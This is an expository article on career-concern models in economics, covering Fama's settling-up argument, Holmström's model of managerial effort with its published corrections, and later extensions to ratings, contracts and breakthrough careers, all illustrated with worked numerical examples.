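# Reputation and Career Concerns as Incentives for Effort and Honest Reporting

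## How reputation can act as an incentive

Career concerns are the incentive that arises because a person's present performance changes what others believe about them, and therefore the pay or post they can expect later. They are studied in economics and game theory, and economists have used them to explain the behaviour of managers, financial analysts, company directors and politicians. In this work, reputation means only an evaluator's current belief about someone's ability, motives or type, stated as a probability or an average. The evaluator may be an employer, a client, voters or a whole labour market.

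Suppose an employer pays a manager for the year in January and cannot see how hard she works. They also cannot write a contract that ties her pay to results, perhaps because no court could check them. If this were her last year of work, she would have no financial reason to do more than the minimum. Similarly, a consultant who has already collected his fee loses no money this year by giving careless or slanted advice. Many people on fixed pay still work hard and advise honestly, some of them from conscience or habit. Economists who study career concerns mostly set conscience aside and ask how hard a self-interested person would work, and how honestly they would advise, given that there will be another employer or client next year.

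### Fama's claim about the labour market

Eugene Fama's *Agency Problems and the Theory of the Firm* (1980) argues that the prospect of future wages can be enough to discipline the managers of a large company. Shareholders in such companies spread their money over many firms, so they have little reason to watch any one of them closely. Fama argued that the main discipline comes from the market for managers' services. A bad year may not affect a manager's current wage, but other employers treat it as information about talent and make lower offers later. Boards of directors also help, and outside takeovers are a last resort. But if future wages respond strongly enough to current performance, Fama held, they resolve the incentive problem by themselves.

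Fama called this mechanism "ex post settling up". A manager who slacks this year earns lower wages later. For the settling up to be complete, employers must be unsure of the manager's talent and of her taste for an easy life, and must infer both from her record. They must also interpret that record rationally. Finally, the change in wages must be large enough to offset what she gains by slacking. Fama admitted that in this general form the last condition "amounts to assuming the desired result", and he then made it concrete with examples.

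In one model, a manager's measured output each year is her expected productivity plus random noise, and her expected productivity itself drifts up or down by random steps. Each year employers pay her their best forecast of her output, which is a weighted average of her past outputs, with weight 1 − φ on last year, φ(1 − φ) on the year before, φ²(1 − φ) on the year before that, and so on. The number φ lies between 0 and 1, and it is closer to 1 when the noise is larger relative to the drift. If φ is 0.5 and she slacks enough to cut this year's output by $1,000, her wage is $500 lower next year than it would have been, $250 lower the year after, $125 lower the year after that, and so on, for a total loss of $1,000. The weights sum to 1 for any φ below 1, so at an interest rate of zero her lost wages eventually add up to the full value of the lost output.

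Because careers end, a manager may not repay the full $1,000. With φ at 0.9, a manager with ten years left would repay only about $650, and one with two years left would repay $190. Fama raised this problem himself. He did not claim that wages always settle up in full, and he treated how close real labour markets come to this as an empirical question. He also recognised that reputation can create too strong an incentive. A young economist, for example, may care about the quality of an article far beyond its value to any publisher, because it affects later job offers. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), the scientific background to that year's economics prize, credits Bengt Holmström with the formal model of the idea, in which effort is generally not at the socially best level.

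### One update with Bayes' rule

Fama's argument depends on how employers revise their beliefs. For example, an evaluator might judge an expert who predicts whether a share will rise or fall. Experts are of two kinds, with the better kind right 80% of the time and the weaker kind 60%. The evaluator initially considers the two kinds equally likely, so the expert's reputation, meaning the probability of being the better kind, starts at 0.50.

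If 100 such experts, 50 of each kind, each make one call, 40 of the better kind and 30 of the weaker kind will be right. Since 40 of the 70 correct experts are the better kind, one correct call raises an expert's reputation from 0.50 to 40/70, or 0.57. Of the 30 experts who are wrong, 10 are the better kind, so one wrong call lowers it to 10/30, or 0.33. These changes follow Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The wrong call moves the belief more than twice as far as the correct one because errors are rarer here and distinguish the two kinds more sharply.

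Before the call, what reputation should the evaluator expect the expert to have after it? A correct call has probability 0.70 and a wrong one 0.30, so the average is 0.70 × 0.571 + 0.30 × 0.333 = 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.50. Expected reputation equals present reputation, and the equality does not depend on the numbers:

P(better | right) × P(right) + P(better | wrong) × P(wrong) = P(better).

Each product on the left is the probability that the expert is the better kind and the call has a particular outcome. Together, the products cover every case in which the expert is the better kind. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale.

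Being tested therefore neither helps nor harms an expert on average if pay rises in proportion to reputation, but often it does not. Suppose a client keeps any expert whose reputation is at least 0.50 and drops the others. An expert who makes no call is certain to keep the client, while one who makes a call loses the client with probability 0.30, even though expected reputation is the same in both cases.

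### Equilibrium, or why anyone works for a fixed average

Reputation can motivate effort even though it cannot rise on average when the evaluator is right about how the expert behaves. Suppose the expert can check his sources before the call, which takes effort that the evaluator cannot see. Checking lifts the two success rates to 90% and 70%. An evaluator who expects him to check will move to 0.56 after a correct call and to 0.25 after a wrong one, so if he does check, his expected reputation is 0.50 as before. If he doesn't check while the evaluator still expects it, he is right only 70% of the time, and his expected reputation falls to about 0.47. Checking therefore doesn't raise his expected reputation above 0.50, but it prevents a loss of about 0.03. If that loss matters more to him than the effort of checking, he checks, and the evaluator's expectation proves correct.

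Such a situation is an equilibrium. For games in which one side has private information, the standard concept is perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which Wolitzky (2024) defines in *Cheap Talk*, a set of MIT lecture notes. Each player's strategy must be the best available, given the other's strategy and the player's own beliefs, and those beliefs must follow from Bayes' rule after any event that the strategies allow. Bayes' rule does not determine beliefs after events that the strategies rule out, so a modeller has to assume what the evaluator would think then.

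There may be more than one equilibrium. If the evaluator expects no checking, a secret check raises the expert's expected reputation by only 0.024, compared with the 0.031 at stake when the evaluator expects checking. An expert who minds the effort of checking as much as a reputation loss of 0.027 will therefore check only if the evaluator expects it, so either expectation proves correct. Equilibrium analysis can thus identify which combinations of conduct and belief can last, but it does not always predict a single outcome.

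### Ability, motives and fixed rules of conduct

The share-picking expert has a reputation for ability. A client might be quite sure that a broker is competent but still doubt his motives, wondering whether he earns a commission on the shares he recommends. In *Reputational cheap talk*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) study experts who want to look well informed, and they point to a separate line of models in which people build a reputation about their preferences.

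Worry about looking biased and worry about looking incompetent can lead to similar conduct. *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (2025) contrasts an adviser who tones down a true but extreme message for fear of looking biased with one who avoids recommending risks because a visible failure would damage a reputation for ability. An outsider who sees only bland advice cannot tell which concern led to it. The remedies may differ, though, since proof that the adviser has no stake would reassure the first adviser but do little for the second. The two concerns can also interfere with each other. *Anonymous Accountability* (2026), which treats ability as the object of reputation and conflict of interest as something to disclose, cites earlier work by Pavesi and Scotti in which the combination makes truthful reporting harder.

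What the evaluator learns also depends on what the reputation is about. In the model of *Good Lies* (2019), a decision maker who always hears the truth learns about the expert's ability but nothing about the expert's bias. If some experts misreport, and they are mainly the biased ones, the reports help to expose them. The decision maker then gets worse advice now but can choose a better adviser later. If the later choices matter enough, even an evaluator who values honesty may not be best served by an equilibrium in which everyone is honest.

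A person can also have a reputation for following a fixed rule of conduct. Game theorists suppose that a player may, with some probability, be a commitment type, who follows a rule such as always telling the truth or always delivering good work, whatever the payoff. An ordinary player, who does weigh payoffs, can then gain by behaving as that type would, because evaluators who see the behaviour think it more likely that the player follows the rule. In their survey *Reputations in Repeated Games*, Mailath and Samuelson (2013) note that the line between a commitment type and a person with unusual motives is blurred. A player who always does the same thing is hard to distinguish from one who enjoys doing it more than anything else.

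They also warn that economists sometimes use "reputation" more loosely, saying that two players who cooperate for fear of retaliation are "maintaining a reputation" for cooperating, although neither doubts what the other is like. In that usage the word describes an equilibrium and adds nothing to the formal analysis. In the narrower sense, reputation requires uncertainty. If everyone already knew the manager's talent, motives and habits for certain, another year of results could not change anyone's opinion of her.

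### What people know about themselves

In the checking example, the expert knew no more about his own ability than the evaluator did. Holmström assumed the same about managers. This assumption is natural for someone starting a career, but it may suit a veteran less well, because he has a long record of successes and failures that a new client has never seen.

With the original numbers, an expert who knows that she is the better kind expects a reputation of 0.80 × 0.571 + 0.20 × 0.333 = 0.52 after one call, and one who knows that he is the weaker kind expects 0.48. The evaluator expects 0.50, the average of the two. The better expert would like to make the call and the weaker one would rather avoid it. Willingness to make the call is therefore evidence of ability, and a weaker expert may have to make it to avoid revealing that he is weak. Economists call this signalling. *Reputation without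 a Control Group* (2026) assumes common uncertainty about ability, which rules out signalling. It contrasts this assumption with a model by Min (2025), which studies the signalling problem that arises when the expert privately knows whether she is informed.

The choice of assumption may not matter much for effort. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences judges that private knowledge complicates the career-concerns model but that most of its lessons still hold. The assumption matters more for decisions and reports, because what a person chooses can reveal how confident they are.

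### Effort, decisions and reports

Reputation can influence how hard people work, what they decide, and what they tell others. Effort is the simplest of these, since it makes good results more likely but is a burden to the person making it. A decision, such as whether to fund a risky project, also determines how much evidence will exist afterwards, because a project that nobody starts can neither succeed nor fail. A report need not be burdensome, since an analyst can type "buy" as easily as "sell". Nobody can inspect the private information behind the analyst's recommendation.

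Game theorists call such costless and unprovable messages cheap talk. They affect outcomes only by changing the listener's beliefs, and there is always a "babbling" equilibrium in which the listener ignores them and the speaker, knowing this, has no reason to make them informative. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the classic result on when cheap talk can be informative. It models an informed sender and a receiver with somewhat different preferences over what the receiver should do. In equilibrium the sender reveals only which of several intervals the truth lies in, and communication can be more informative the closer the two parties' preferences are. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) identifies incorrect statements in the proof that these equilibria exist and gives a correct proof, so the theorem still holds.

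In Crawford and Sobel's model, the sender shades the truth to steer the receiver's action. An expert with career concerns wants to appear able instead. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model of reputational cheap talk, the expert receives a private signal about the state of the world, such as the future profit of an investment, and sends a message to an evaluator. The evaluator later sees the actual state, compares it with the message and updates the belief about the expert's ability. The expert cares only about that belief, either for the fees it will bring or for the esteem. Because wanting to look accurate is different from wanting to reveal the signal, the expert may not report the signal honestly, even though nobody in the model wants a bad investment and the evaluator can check the advice against the facts.

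### What each kind of evidence can show

A mathematical model can show what follows from stated assumptions and which assumption makes two predictions differ, but it cannot measure how strong an effect is in an actual profession. Career data come from real jobs with real money at stake, but researchers typically know little about the information on which people based their decisions, as Koch, Morgenstern and Raab explain in *Career concerns incentives*. People also choose their employers, so incentives may not explain all of a change in output. In Edward Lazear's study of a car-glass company, cited by the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, output per worker rose by 44% when the company switched from fixed pay to piece rates after a change of management. Only about half of the gain came from the effect of incentives on the average worker, and the rest came from more productive people choosing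 to work there. Changes in disclosure rules can reduce this problem because the people who must follow a new rule usually did not choose it, though other things may change in the same months. Laboratory experimenters can set each participant's ability, control who sees which signal and ask participants what they believe. But the careers they create last an hour or two and involve small sums, so their results are better evidence of whether people reason as the models assume than of how much reputation matters at work.

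## Holmström's model of effort

Fama described how a manager's wages would follow her record, but did not model how she would choose her effort. Holmström (1999) modelled that choice in *Managerial Incentive Problems* and concluded that Fama was right only under narrow assumptions. Holmström wrote the article in April 1982 for a volume in honour of a business-school rector in Helsinki. It appeared in a journal seventeen years later with little changed beyond technical details, and economists often cite it with both dates.

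### Output, wages and beliefs

A manager works for many periods. Her output in period t is the sum of three things:

y_t = η + a_t + ε_t

Here η is her ability, which stays fixed for now, a_t is her effort and ε_t is luck. Everyone sees her output, but only she sees her effort. Nobody, including her, knows her ability. She and the employers start with the same belief about it, a normal distribution with mean m_1 and precision h_1 (one divided by the variance). Luck is also normally distributed, with mean zero and precision h_ε, and is independent from one period to the next.

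Effort costs her g(a), and each extra unit costs more than the last. She is indifferent to risk and wants the largest possible total of wages minus effort costs, with each period counting β times as much as the one before, where β is her discount factor. She cannot sign a contract that ties her pay to output, and she receives her wage at the start of each period. Employers compete for her and are also indifferent to risk, so they bid her wage up to the output they expect:

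w_t = m_t + a_t*

The first term is their current estimate of her ability, and the second is the effort they expect from her. If there were only one period, or if everyone already knew her ability, she would take the wage and make no effort.

At the end of the period employers see y_t, in which ability, effort and luck are mixed together. They can work out how much effort it was in her interest to supply, though, so they subtract that amount and treat the remainder, z_t = y_t − a_t*, as a noisy reading of her ability. For normal distributions, Bayes' rule then reduces to a weighted average:

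m_{t+1} = (h_t m_t + h_ε z_t) / (h_t + h_ε)

The precision of the belief rises by h_ε each period, so h_{t+1} = h_t + h_ε. In period s, each past reading has a weight of h_ε/h_s, the precision of the noise divided by the precision of the belief at that time. If h_1 and h_ε both equal 1, this weight is 1/s. The first reading then has a weight of one half in period 2, and the estimate in period 3 is the plain average of the initial mean and two readings.

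### Why she works although nobody is fooled

Suppose that both precisions are 1, β is 0.9 and effort a costs a²/2. In equilibrium, employers expect an effort of about 1.56 in the first period. If they initially estimate her ability at 10, they pay her 11.56. If her output is then 13.56, they subtract the expected effort of 1.56 to get 12, and raise their estimate of her ability to 11, halfway between 10 and 12.

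If she had secretly worked one unit less, the reading would have been one unit lower, whatever her ability and luck. Her wage would be lower by 1/2 in period 2, by 1/3 in period 3, by 1/4 in period 4 and so on. With a discount factor of 0.9 per period, those losses are 0.45 + 0.27 + 0.18 + 0.13 + …, or about 1.56 in total. Working one unit less would have saved her only 1.06 in effort costs. Secretly working one unit more would have gained her the same 1.56 in later wages at an extra cost of 2.06. Either change would leave her worse off by 0.50, so she works as much as employers expect.

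Employers correctly anticipate how much effort the worker will make, so they never mistake it for talent. She keeps making that effort because, if she did less, they would think she was less talented. Holmström compares her position to a rat race.

At her best choice, one more unit of effort costs exactly as much as it adds to the discounted value of her later wages:

g'(a_t*) = Σ β^(s−t) × h_ε/h_s, summed over s = t+1, t+2, t+3, …

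The left-hand side is the marginal cost of effort, which is a when the cost is a²/2. Holmström's equation 10 starts the sum at s = t, which is one period too early. She has already been paid for period t, so her effort in that period can first affect her wage in period t+1. The equation would put first-period effort in the example at 2.56 instead of 1.56. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"*, corrects this and several other errors in the derivation, and finds that Holmström's results do not change qualitatively.

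Her ability does not appear in the condition. One more unit of effort raises the reading by one unit whether or not a manager is talented, so talented and untalented managers work equally hard. Her past results don't appear either, so a lucky or bad year doesn't change her effort. This helps to explain why private knowledge of one's own ability matters less for effort than for decisions and reports. Acemoglu (2024) notes in his MIT lecture slides, *Career Concerns and Multitasking*, that the same results hold when the worker knows her ability.

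Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole called this kind of behaviour "signal jamming", and Holmström adopted the name. Unlike ordinary signalling, it does not require private knowledge of one's own ability. Holmström's manager has private information only about her effort, which others observe through noisy output.

The condition also determines a single level of effort for each period. The example of the share-picking expert who could check his sources had two equilibria, because checking changed how much a correct call revealed about him. In Holmström's model, effort only adds to output, so employers can subtract the amount they expect. Gan and Li (2025), in *Robust Contracting with Career Concerns*, identify this additive form as the reason much of the literature avoids multiple equilibria. They credit Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1999) with an example in which effort multiplies ability and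 there are several equilibria.

### Too much effort early and too little later

Effort is efficient when the disutility of one more unit equals the output it adds. Each unit of effort produces one unit of output, so efficiency requires g'(a) = 1, which in the example means an effort of 1. Her actual effort is about 1.56 in the first period, 1.23 in the second, 1.04 in the third and 0.90 in the fourth. It falls to 0.53 by the tenth and continues to fall towards zero.

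Effort declines because employers learn how able the worker is. After one period they move their estimate halfway towards a new reading, but after nine periods they move it only a tenth of the way. Once they are nearly sure of her ability, she gains almost nothing from one more good result. For the same reason, a newcomer employers know less about will work harder than one who arrives with a long record.

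Employers do not benefit from her early overwork, because they have already paid for it. Her first wage includes 1.56 for effort that costs her 1.21, which leaves her 0.34. If she could commit to an effort of 1, employers would pay her 1 for it, the cost would be 0.50 and she would keep 0.50. She cannot, because employers know that she would be tempted to do more to impress them. In the tenth period she is tempted to do too little instead, and she keeps about 0.39.

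Effort also depends on the length of the career. If it lasts two periods, first-period effort satisfies g'(a_1) = β h_ε/(h_1 + h_ε), which is 0.45 in the example. Acemoglu attributes the shortfall to two "leakages": the reward comes a period late, and employers credit only part of any extra output to ability. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), another set of lecture notes, expresses that part as the variance of ability divided by the combined variance of ability and noise. Each leakage multiplies the incentive by a fraction below 1, so a two-period manager always works too little.

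In a longer career, today's output can raise more future wages. With three periods, effort in the example is 0.72, then 0.30, then zero. First-period effort exceeds the efficient level once the career lasts five periods, and with forty periods it is nearly the same as in an endless career. Acemoglu shows that in a long enough career, workers exert too much effort when young and too little when old, and he invites readers to compare assistant professors with tenured ones.

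### When ability drifts

Effort fades in this version because employers eventually learn a worker's ability. To keep reputation valuable, Holmström let ability change by a random step each period, η_{t+1} = η_t + δ_t, where the steps are independent and have mean zero. Fama had used the same process for a manager's expected productivity.

Old results now become less informative as time passes. Employers gain precision from each new output and lose some to each random step, until the gain and the loss balance. From then on they revise their estimate by the same rule every period, keeping a weight μ* on the old estimate and putting 1 − μ* on the new reading. If r is the variance of the steps divided by the variance of the noise, then

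μ* = 1 + r/2 − √(r²/4 + r)

When ability hardly changes, r is close to 0 and μ* is close to 1, so employers mostly keep their old opinion. When ability changes a lot compared with the noise, employers rely mainly on the latest result.

One more unit of effort raises next period's wage by 1 − μ*. The period after that, employers keep a share μ* of the higher estimate, so the wage is higher by μ*(1 − μ*), then by μ*²(1 − μ*), and so on. Discounting these gains and adding them up gives the condition for stationary effort, the constant level that she supplies once the weights have settled:

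g'(a*) = β(1 − μ*) / (1 − βμ*)

Heinsalu confirms this formula but shows that it does not follow from Holmström's equation 21 as printed. That equation starts its sum in the right period but multiplies each term by an extra factor of μ. It therefore implies that effort vanishes when ability changes very fast, whereas under the correct formula effort is close to β.

Let β be 0.9 and the cost of effort be a²/2. If r = 1, μ* is 0.38 and effort is about 0.85. If the random steps have only a hundredth of the variance of the noise, so that r = 0.01, μ* is 0.90 and effort is about 0.46. Employers still eventually credit her for good work in the second case, but most of the credit comes so late that it is worth little to her today.

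Holmström shows in Proposition 1 that, in general, stationary effort never exceeds the efficient level. It comes closer to that level if the manager is more patient, her ability is more variable, or her output is less noisy. More variable ability strengthens her incentive to work because it makes employers respond faster to recent results.

### Fama's case and the missing drift

If β equals 1, the right-hand side of the condition becomes (1 − μ*)/(1 − μ*), which is 1, and effort is efficient. This is Fama's full settling up, and μ* is what he called φ. With φ at 0.5, a manager who cut her output by $1,000 eventually repaid all of it through lower wages. If she discounts at β = 0.9 a period, those lost wages are worth only about $818 to her today, so she slacks a little and her effort settles at 0.82 instead of 1.

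When β = 1, the manager's effort is efficient however much or little her ability drifts, provided that it drifts at all. Holmström found this striking, because effort dies out entirely when ability is fixed. The result holds because a manager who does not discount counts the whole reward at full value, however late it comes. When r is 0.0001, a unit of extra output raises her next wage by only about 0.01, and half of the total reward arrives more than 69 periods later. With β at 0.99 she would supply an effort of only about 0.50, and with β at 0.9 about 0.08. For any β below 1, stationary effort falls smoothly to zero as the drift disappears, so the jump from efficient effort to zero occurs only at β = 1.

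Holmström's description of the jump is not quite accurate. Heinsalu points out that without drift, the gains from effort at β = 1 (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … in the example) add up to infinity, so the condition implies unlimited effort, not zero effort as Holmström wrote. Even with drift, the manager's total payoff over an endless career is infinite at β = 1, so no choice of effort is strictly the best. Heinsalu suggests defining her choice as the effort that solves the condition, and the rest of the analysis then goes through. Fama's case is therefore better understood as what happens when β gets very close to 1 while ability keeps drifting.

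### The path to the stationary level

A new manager's effort initially differs from the stationary level, because employers may know more or less about her than they will later. The table shows her effort in the example for fixed ability and for two rates of drift. All three rows use β = 0.9, an effort cost of a²/2 and initial precisions of 1, so efficient effort is 1 in each.

| Ability | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 10 | Period 20 | Long run |
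|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1.56 | 1.23 | 1.04 | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0 |
| Slow drift (r = 0.01) | 1.45 | 1.14 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Fast drift (r = 1) | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

With slow drift, the precision of employers' beliefs about her ability rises from 1 towards about 9.5. Employers know least about her at the start, so she works hardest then. With fast drift, precision falls from 1 to about 0.62. Employers know more about her ability at the start than they will later, so they give less weight to her first results than to later ones, and her effort rises over time.

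Holmström proves in Proposition 2 that these patterns are general. Effort moves steadily towards the stationary level, from above if employers initially know less than they will in the long run and from below if they know more. He tracks the weight on the old estimate from one period to the next using the rule μ_{t+1} = 1/(2 + r − μ_t), which has only one fixed point between 0 and 1. Heinsalu found a faulty step in the proof and repaired it, so the proposition still holds.

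Holmström thought that starting from above was the usual case, since employers normally learn more about people as their careers go on. As evidence that younger people work harder, he cited a study by James Medoff and Katharine Abraham that measured the productivity of different age groups within job categories. The study suggested that younger workers were more productive, but he called the evidence "not overwhelmingly strong". The inference also requires people in the same job to be about equally able. If firms promote their best young workers, the older people who remain in a job may produce less because they are less able, even if they work just as hard.

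The path of effort also matters for Fama's claim, because effort can take a long time to reach its stationary level. With slow drift and no discounting, long-run effort in the example is exactly efficient, but effort is about 2.6 in the first period and still about 1.2 in the tenth. A manager with a twenty-period career would work too hard for much of it.

### When output is not a simple sum

In the model so far, an extra unit of output looks to employers like an extra unit of ability, which is worth one unit of output in every later period. Holmström gave three examples in which this match fails. To keep the first two simple, he removed the noise from output, so employers can infer ability exactly from a single result and the whole reward for effort comes in the next wage. With the original additive technology and no discounting, effort would then be efficient in every period.

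In the first example output is f(η) + a, where η is ability, a is effort and f is some curve. When employers see one more unit of output, they raise their estimate of ability by an amount that depends on the slope of f at today's ability. The next wage then depends on the slope at tomorrow's ability, which will have drifted. The return to effort is therefore the average ratio of tomorrow's slope to today's, which need not equal 1. If f is the exponential function and the random steps in ability have a standard deviation of 0.5, the average is about 1.13, and with an effort cost of a²/2 the worker works 13% too much. In general, the worker does too much if the slope of f is a convex function of ability and too little if it is concave.

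In the second example, output is effort times ability, a × η. Effort costs a²/2, so the efficient effort equals her expected ability, m. Holmström calculated that the private return to effort would be m² + σ², where σ² is the variance of the drift. He concluded that she would overwork when employers think highly of her and underwork when they do not. The claim that she would underwork is doubtful, because employers who expect an effort of m have to divide output by m to infer her ability, and his formula omits that division. After including it and allowing for the extra effort that a higher reputation obliges her to make next period, the private return is m + σ²/m. This is above the efficient return of m at every level of ability, so she would always be tempted to overwork.

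Job matching is the third example. Suppose output in a small job equals ability, while output in a big job is twice ability minus 10. Anyone with an ability above 10 belongs in the big job, where each extra unit of ability adds two units of output. A manager in the small job who might soon qualify for the big one can gain more from looking able than her extra output is worth today. The same happens whenever firms sort people into jobs by perceived ability, because output across the jobs then rises faster at higher levels of ability, even if it rises at a constant rate within each job. Holmström compared this to students who work hard for grades in a course that teaches them nothing useful.

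### The limits Holmström stated

Holmström judged that reputation alone leads to efficient effort only under "quite restrictive conditions". Even then, he considered the most obvious objection to be that his model leaves out most people's dislike of risk. A manager whose wage follows her record bears all the risk of bad luck. An employer who is indifferent to risk could insure her against some of it, so a market that only revises wages is not the best arrangement.

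Holmström therefore expected formal contracts to remain important. He hoped the model would still predict, once economists added contracts to it, that managers need extra incentives least early in their careers, when concern for their reputation already motivates them strongly, and in occupations where pay rises steeply with perceived ability. The second half of the article turns from effort to investment, where he argued that concern for reputation can create a problem that would not otherwise exist.

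In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), Holmström gave more attention to reputation inside firms. He expected it to be a stronger motive there than in the open market, because employees usually know whom they have to impress. It can be strong enough to make bonuses unnecessary, but it can also lead people to waste time pleasing their superiors, or to favour the parts of a job that others can see. He suggested that a firm that finds the motive too strong can weaken it by basing raises and promotions on seniority.

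## Later models of effort, ratings and contracts

Economists have since dropped the main assumptions of Holmström's model one at a time, which changed some of his conclusions about effort.

### What employers can see

Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1999), in *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part I*, derived a formula for the strength of career concerns that applies to almost any measure of performance. In their two-period model, a worker chooses her effort a, and employers then observe a result y, which could be a sales figure, an exam grade or several numbers. Her next wage is their estimate of her ability η, given that result and the effort they expected.

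Let f(y|a) be the probability of result y when her effort is a, averaged over her possible abilities and luck. Employers cannot see her effort, so a little more of it does not change the wage attached to any result. It only makes some results more likely and others less likely. The proportional change in the probability of y is f_a/f, where f_a is the derivative of f with respect to effort. These changes average to zero because probabilities add up to 1.

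The gain in her expected wage is the average of the wage multiplied by f_a/f. Since f_a/f has a mean of zero, that average is a covariance. The wage is itself the average ability of people with result y, so ability can take its place in the covariance. Setting the discounted gain equal to the marginal cost of effort gives the equilibrium condition:

β × cov(η, f_a/f) = g'(a*)

Career concerns are therefore strong when effort makes people more likely to get the results that able people tend to get. In Holmström's additive model, the covariance is the weight that employers put on new output. In the two-period example, where ability and luck both have a variance of 1, that weight is 1/2 and effort is again 0.45.

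Now suppose employers also see a test score that she cannot influence, equal to her ability plus noise with a variance of 1. The score helps them judge her, but they now have two equally good readings of her ability, so the weight on output falls from 1/2 to 1/3 and her effort falls from 0.45 to 0.30. If they instead see a measure of her luck, such as an index of market conditions with the same amount of noise, they can also judge her better, because they can remove half of the variance of luck from her output. The weight on output then rises to 2/3 and her effort rises to 0.60.

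Dewatripont and colleagues give a general rule for such cases. For a given output that employers already see, an extra measure strengthens incentives if a higher value is both good news about ability and more likely with more effort, or if it is neither. The measure weakens incentives if only one of these is true. A high test score is good news about ability. But if she reached a given output with more effort, she must have had less ability or luck, which makes a high score less likely. The test score therefore weakens her incentive.

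An employer who writes a formal contract can choose to ignore an unhelpful measure, whereas employers in a labour market will use a test score once they have seen it.

Sometimes employers should also see less detail about the one measure they have. In an example from the article, a student's talent is 0, 1 or 5 with equal probability. Working adds 1 to her grade and costs her, say, 0.5. If employers see the exact grade, working can at most make a student of talent 0 look like one of talent 1, an expected gain of 1/3, so she shirks. Suppose instead that employers see only whether she passed, meaning that her grade was at least 1. If they expect her to work, everyone passes and a pass is worth 2, the average talent. Shirking would give her a one-in-three chance of failing and being valued at 0. That expected loss of 2/3 is more than the 0.5 that working costs her, so she works.

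The example depends on the large gap between talents of 1 and 5, which makes it valuable to be grouped with the best students. Dewatripont and colleagues prove that exact grades give the stronger incentive when talent and luck both follow log-concave distributions, a class that includes the normal. They also describe a machine operator whose productivity nobody can measure, though employers can see how worn the machine is. More work causes more wear, so publishing the only available measure leads him to work less in order to look like someone who handles machines well.

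### Adding a formal contract

Robert Gibbons and Kevin J. Murphy added contracts to Holmström's model in 1992. They kept output additive and normally distributed, but allowed each employer to pay a fixed sum plus a share b of output, which is the slope of the contract. Their worker dislikes risk, so an employer does not simply hand her all of the output. In a two-period career, her effort in the first period satisfies

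g'(a_1) = b_1 + β(1 − b_2)k

where k is the share of any surprise in output that employers credit to ability, or 1/2 in the example. The first term is the incentive from the contract and the second is the return through her career. The factor 1 − b_2 appears because a better reputation raises the fixed part of her next pay, and the fixed part covers only the share of output that she will not receive as a bonus.

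Suppose that she does not discount the future, that effort costs a²/2, and that she would give up an amount equal to a quarter of the variance of her total pay to avoid the risk. In the last period she has no career ahead of her, so the whole incentive must come from the contract, and the best slope is about 0.57. In the first period the best total incentive is about 0.36, of which 0.21 comes from her career and the remaining 0.14 from the contract.

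The slope rises from 0.14 to 0.57. Half of this rise replaces the lost career return, and the other half comes from risk. In the first period employers know less about her ability, so her output is harder to predict, and her later bonus will expose her to the same uncertainty again. An employer who cares about her exposure to risk therefore keeps the early slope low. Over a longer career, the optimal slope rises as retirement approaches. Gibbons and Murphy tested this prediction on the pay of chief executives.

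### Work that leads to one breakthrough

In some careers, employers do not see a steady stream of output. A researcher may work for years before one discovery establishes her reputation, or may never make one. Bonatti and Hörner (2017) modelled such a career in *Career concerns with exponential learning*. A skilled worker who supplies effort u has a breakthrough at rate λ + u, where λ is the rate without effort, while an unskilled worker never has one. At first, nobody knows whether the worker is skilled.

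Employers keep lowering p, their estimate of the probability that the worker is skilled, for as long as she has no breakthrough. If p starts at 0.50 and a skilled worker has a 50% chance of a breakthrough within a year, a year without one lowers p to 0.33. If employers expected enough effort to raise that chance to 70%, a year without a breakthrough lowers p to 0.23. Effort therefore affects how much employers learn, unlike in Holmström's model.

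Before a breakthrough, her wage w is what employers expect her to produce, p(λ + u), with the value of a breakthrough set at 1. Afterwards everyone knows that she is skilled, and she earns v until the career ends at date T. Her effort at date t satisfies

c'(u_t) = ∫ π(t,s) × [v − w_s + c(u_s)] ds, over all dates s from t to T

Here c is the cost of effort and π(t,s) is the probability, seen from date t, that she is skilled and would still be without a breakthrough at date s. The bracket is how much better off a proven worker is at date s, because she earns v instead of w_s and no longer makes the effort.

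The wage in that bracket makes effort at different dates substitutes. Suppose a proven worker earns 10 a month, and an unproven worker will earn 6 next month and bear an effort cost of 1. A breakthrough today is then worth 10 − (6 − 1) = 5 to the unproven worker next month. If employers expect her to work harder next month, they might pay her 8, and her effort cost might be 2. The breakthrough is then worth only 10 − (8 − 2) = 4, so she works less today. Holmström's condition has no such link, because in it the reward for one more unit of output does not depend on how much she will earn.

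In equilibrium, effort rises and then falls, but only for workers who have not yet succeeded. Early on, employers are hopeful and pay such a worker well, so she has less to gain from proving herself. As failures lower her wage, a breakthrough becomes more valuable and she works harder. Later, she doubts her own skill and has little time left to enjoy success, so her effort falls, reaching zero at the end. Her wage also has a single peak if the cost of effort meets a mild condition, which a quadratic cost satisfies.

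The equilibrium is also unique, which is surprising because two-period models in which effort and talent reinforce each other can have several equilibria. The single peak comes from the wages that a successful worker gives up. It does not depend on effort and talent reinforcing each other, since Bonatti and Hörner found that it also occurs when effort helps unskilled workers as much as skilled ones.

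The worker does "too little, too late", in their phrase, whatever positive wages employers pay before a breakthrough. She does too little because she ignores the breakthrough's value to her employer and takes into account the wages she would lose if it happened. In the last moment before T, she makes no effort, though a planner who cared about total output would still want some. Her effort comes too late because a planner limited to the same total effort would use it sooner. On some late dates she may work harder than the planner would have asked, because she has tried less so far and is more hopeful about her skill than she would be under the planner's schedule.

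They compared the predicted wages with records from one American service firm, where the real pay of employees who went eight years without promotion rose and then fell. They acknowledge that learning combined with growing experience could produce the same pattern.

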